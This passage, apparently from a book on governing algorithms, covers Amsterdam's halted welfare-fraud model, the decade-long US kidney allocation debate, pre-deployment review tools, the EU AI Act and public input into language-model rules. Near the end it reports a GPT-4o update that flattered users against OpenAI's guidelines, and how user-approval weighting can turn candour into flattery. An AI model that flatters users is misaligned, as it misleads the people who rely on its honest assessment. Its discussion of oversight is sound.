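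Some of this was a technical error. More than half of the training cases had the label "worth investigating", but caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. It found no such simple explanation for the reversed bias. The published accounts differ on whether caseworkers checked the same applications in parallel. Lighthouse Reports states in its methodology that they did not, in which case the city had no direct comparison for the pilot's results.

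De Koning and others wanted about another year to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The pilot worked as a check because the city had decided beforehand what would count as failure, and because an official outside the technical team could stop the project. Ending the pilot did not make the system fair, however, because applications went back to the caseworkers, whose own bias the city had measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back to the caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

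Stopping the pilot also left the council's original question unanswered. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. That would have meant choosing a different target, which the city could have considered in 2019 with almost no effort.

Publishing information about a system doesn't guarantee that outsiders will learn how it performed. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. It still describes the model as better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate, and it doesn't report the pilot's results.

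### Ten years of argument over kidneys

American transplant doctors and patients had far longer to argue over a different algorithm, which determines who is offered a kidney from a deceased donor. David Robinson reconstructed the debate in *Voices in the Code* (2022). More than 100,000 people are waiting, and the algorithm helps coordinate about 15,000 transplants a year. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the allocation rules. Under a federal regulation issued in 2000, these must balance efficient use of organs with fair access, as *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system* explains.

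By 2003 the rules were wasting some of the benefit. An older patient might receive a young donor's kidney that would outlast them, while a young patient received an old kidney and later needed another. The first proposal was to maximise life years from transplant, which *Estimating the Benefit of Transplant Over Dialysis in Candidates Over 55 Years* defines as

expected survival with a transplant − expected survival without one.

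Suppose a 25-year-old could expect to live 45 more years with a transplant and 25 without one, while a 60-year-old could expect 15 with and 8 without. The younger patient would gain 20 years and the older one 7, so the kidney goes to the younger patient, even though the older one would die much sooner without it. Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book* records that this way of allocating kidneys was especially popular with doctors, who thought a year of one person's life should count the same as a year of anyone else's.

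In February 2007 hundreds of people discussed the plan at a hotel in Dallas. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, was the first speaker without a medical degree or a doctorate. He argued that the proposal would penalise people who had looked after themselves and so needed a transplant later in life. In a talk at Data & Society, Robinson also described a simulation in which the proposal tripled the share of transplants going to people in their twenties and cut the share going to people over 50 by about half. The committees considering the proposal rejected it.

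| Proposal | Who would get the kidneys | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Life years from transplant | Whoever would gain the most years | The committees rejected it because of its effect on older patients |
| "20/80" | The best 20 percent of kidneys would go to the 20 percent of patients likely to live longest, and the rest to people close to the donor's age | The government argued that it broke the law on age discrimination |
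| The rules of December 2014 | The best 20 percent as in the "20/80" plan, and the rest mostly by waiting time | The OPTN adopted it |

According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), the second proposal limited the age difference between donor and recipient to 15 years. The final rules still favoured people likely to live longest, but only for a fifth of the kidneys.

The 2014 rules also changed how to count waiting time. Previously it started when a patient joined the list, which favoured people with good access to doctors. Under the new rules it could start when the patient began dialysis, the treatment that cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Patients who had joined the list late gained years of credit, and the gap between racial groups in the monthly chance of a transplant narrowed greatly.

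### Why patients could follow the trade-off

Patients could object to the life-years proposal without understanding the formula, because the simulation showed how many transplants people of each age would receive. A chart of predictive accuracy would have given them much less to argue about. Van der Vliet wanted to know something similar about Smart Check.

The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which is separate from the organisation that runs the matching, simulated the proposals and publishes hundreds of pages of analysis a year. Patients who distrusted a proposal could use the registry's figures instead of hiring their own statisticians. Robinson nevertheless found that understanding the published documents required talking to people who knew the system.

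Patients had some formal power as well. Under the OPTN's bylaws, transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families hold at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves the algorithm. Many participants met face to face for years, and some activists were patients of the doctors writing the policy.

Robinson says people were "worn down" until they could accept an imperfect compromise that they had helped to make, but does not claim that they reached a consensus. During those years, the old rules kept matching some young patients with kidneys that would not last. Ten years of debate may be worthwhile for a national system that affects tens of thousands of lives, but few teams could spend that long on one model.

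The people who took part were not typical patients either. Robinson pointed out that someone who can attend a meeting on a Tuesday evening probably has better health care than most. Patients who never got onto the waiting list were even less likely to be heard, and a fairer ranking of the list doesn't help them. Transplant centres can lose their right to operate if too many of their transplants fail, so they have a reason to turn away people with nobody to care for them at home.

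Lay participants can also be prejudiced. In the early 1960s a Seattle hospital team with four dialysis machines asked a committee that included a minister, a housewife and a banker to choose which medically suitable patients would be treated. The committee had no clear rules, and reporting at the time suggested that it preferred men who supported families. In the later debate, laypeople were asked to help write a general rule that everyone could read, which made such preferences easier to challenge.

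Even so, geography got almost no attention in ten years of debate. The country was divided into donation zones, and a kidney usually went first to someone in the donor's zone. Median waiting times were more than twice as long in some groups of states as in others. Of the factors the registry compared that should not affect a patient's chances, including education and ethnicity, the donation zone made the biggest difference. But many transplant centres benefited from the existing zones, and nobody had the political will to reopen the subject.

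In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued over a similar rule for lungs. Under that rule, a lung donated in nearby New Jersey could go to a less urgent patient there because New Jersey was in a different zone. Within a week, the OPTN replaced the zones for lungs with circles around the donor's hospital. It later did the same for kidneys. The lawsuit quickly brought about a change that the consultation had not, but it left almost no time to simulate the effects.

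### How the kidney rules have changed since

Laboratories used to estimate kidney function with equations that included a patient's race, which made Black patients' kidneys look healthier and delayed their place on the waiting list. In 2023, another policy change gave them back the lost time. According to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, the change led to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings, but the rate has since begun to fall again. The OPTN has also removed race from its quality score for donated kidneys.

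A larger redesign has stalled. Under "continuous distribution", each patient would get one overall score instead of a place in a series of categories, so someone has to decide how much each factor counts. In an OPTN exercise (2022), 431 volunteers from across the transplant community compared pairs of imaginary patients to show which factors they thought should count most. The volunteers were not a representative sample of patients, but the kidney committee could test their answers in simulations.

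The committee also considered going beyond the top 20 percent when matching long-lasting kidneys to patients with long expected survival. It decided against this, partly because the scores might not be accurate enough across the whole range and partly because of the effect on patients in the middle. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024* (2024) describes how the board added new goals in September 2023, including fewer unused kidneys.

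The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, then ordered the OPTN to pause the redesign from July 2025 and deal first with organs going to people further down the list than the rules allow. At the July meeting minuted by the OPTN (2025), one committee member objected that both pieces of work could continue at once. The project was still on hold at the committee's November meeting, according to the OPTN (2025) summary. In *A Year in Review* (2026), published almost four years after the 431 participants gave their views, HRSA promised to release the resulting proposals on out-of-order allocation for public comment but gave no date for resuming the redesign.

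Minutes from the OPTN (2026) board's February meeting show that the board had changed the lung allocation rules through emergency action, with public comment to follow within six months. The same month, patient groups complained in a letter published by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) that decision-makers appeared to have overridden the lung committee's unanimous advice. An emergency can justify changing a rule before consulting the public, but by the time the public comments, the new rule may already have determined who received some of the lungs.

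### Reviewing a proposal before anyone builds it

Most public agencies have neither an independent registry nor ten years to spare, but they can ask the main questions earlier. Anna Kawakami, Amanda Coston and colleagues (2024) developed *The Situate AI Guidebook* with agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates from four American public agencies and three advocacy groups. The guidebook gives them questions to discuss before they decide whether to go ahead with a proposed system. The questions cover four subjects:

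- the system's goals and intended use
- its legal and social implications
- the limits of the data and the model
- how the agency would govern the system

Kawakami and colleagues' guidebook would have suited the Participation Council, because it lets people conclude that a system is a bad idea before anyone has spent money on it. It also brings in frontline workers, who might have warned the Allegheny team about custody disputes. But Kawakami and colleagues describe how they designed the guidebook and do not test whether agencies that use it choose differently. Like a voluntary checklist, it depends on managers who are willing to accept a recommendation against a system.

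Stanford University gave researchers a stronger reason to take part by making an ethics review a condition of receiving certain AI grants (Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues, *Ethics and Society Review*, 2021). University ethics boards usually consider only the people who take part in a study, but this review also covers harm to society. Researchers write a statement about their project's risks and how they will reduce them, then revise it with a panel of academics from several disciplines.

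After the first year, all of the researchers surveyed were willing to submit future projects to the review, and 58 percent thought it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be between 37 and 77 percent. The answers are also self-reported, with no comparison group, and researchers who depend on a university for grants may be reluctant to criticize its review. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse of the research, and whose data the researchers would use.

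The programme's best feature is its timing. A researcher who hasn't yet hired anyone or collected data can easily change a target or a dataset. Ethics staff at technology companies often saw a model just before its launch, when such changes were harder.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these practices into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and welfare. Before putting such a system on the market or into service, its provider must assess and reduce its risks, examine its data for bias, prepare technical documents and arrange for human oversight. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand. Public bodies must register their use of most such systems and assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must cover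 who is likely to be affected, how they could be harmed and what the organisation will do if that happens.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and welfare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

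A duty to set metrics and thresholds in advance could make a team notice a choice it would otherwise leave to a software default. But the Act does not specify how many needless investigations are acceptable for each mistake found. It encourages but does not require public bodies to involve representatives of affected people when they assess a system. Amsterdam had already carried out a human rights assessment, tested for bias, trained its staff and published an entry in a register. A city could do all of that under the Act without deciding whether it should profile welfare applicants.

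### Published rules for language models

Companies that develop general-purpose language models face a harder problem, because their systems affect people in almost every country and have no single use to review. Anthropic has published what it calls a constitution for its Claude models, which is similar to OpenAI's Model Spec. Both documents cover value questions such as what a model should do when the company that built an app and the person using it want different things, or when answering a request could help most people who make it but enable a few to cause harm.

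Outsiders can dispute a published rule and point out when a model breaks it. The flattering GPT-4o update, for example, went against OpenAI's guidelines. But many of the choices that determine a model's behaviour stay private. A rule that a model should be both honest and kind does not specify how much weight user approval gets in training. In the earlier business plan example, a small change in that weight turned candour into flattery, and the company could have published the same rule with either weight. Outsiders usually can't see the instructions to raters or the test scores that would stop a release, either. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since detailed tests are easier to cheat on once they are public, but it means that people can debate a principle without knowing how the company applied it.

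Both companies have also asked members of the public what the rules should be. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to let about 1,000 Americans propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The researchers turned the most widely supported proposals into a constitution and trained a small model on it. This model showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, on a test covering nine social characteristics, and did about equally well on language and mathematics.

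The experiment showed that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It also left important decisions to the researchers, who chose whom to invite, removed some statements, merged similar ones and converted the rest for use in training. Bachmann and colleagues argue that decisions about how much weight to give each group's views should themselves be made democratically. Here the company made those decisions and also chose what to do with the result. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its main models.

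In a similar exercise in 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge different replies to the same requests, then compared their views with the Model Spec. It reported that they mostly agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they did not. The participants were a tiny fraction of the more than one billion people who use AI, and averaging their views could hide strong objections from a small group. This kind of exercise is much quicker and cheaper than the kidney debate, but participants have no seats on a board and cannot insist on a change.

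Judging replies helps people understand a rule's effects better than voting on an abstract principle does. For choices that are still private, companies could train two versions of a model with different weights on user approval and show the public how each responds to a flawed business plan or to someone in distress. Before the company chose a version, an independent organisation could run the comparison, as the transplant registry did for kidneys, and publish which users each version served worse.
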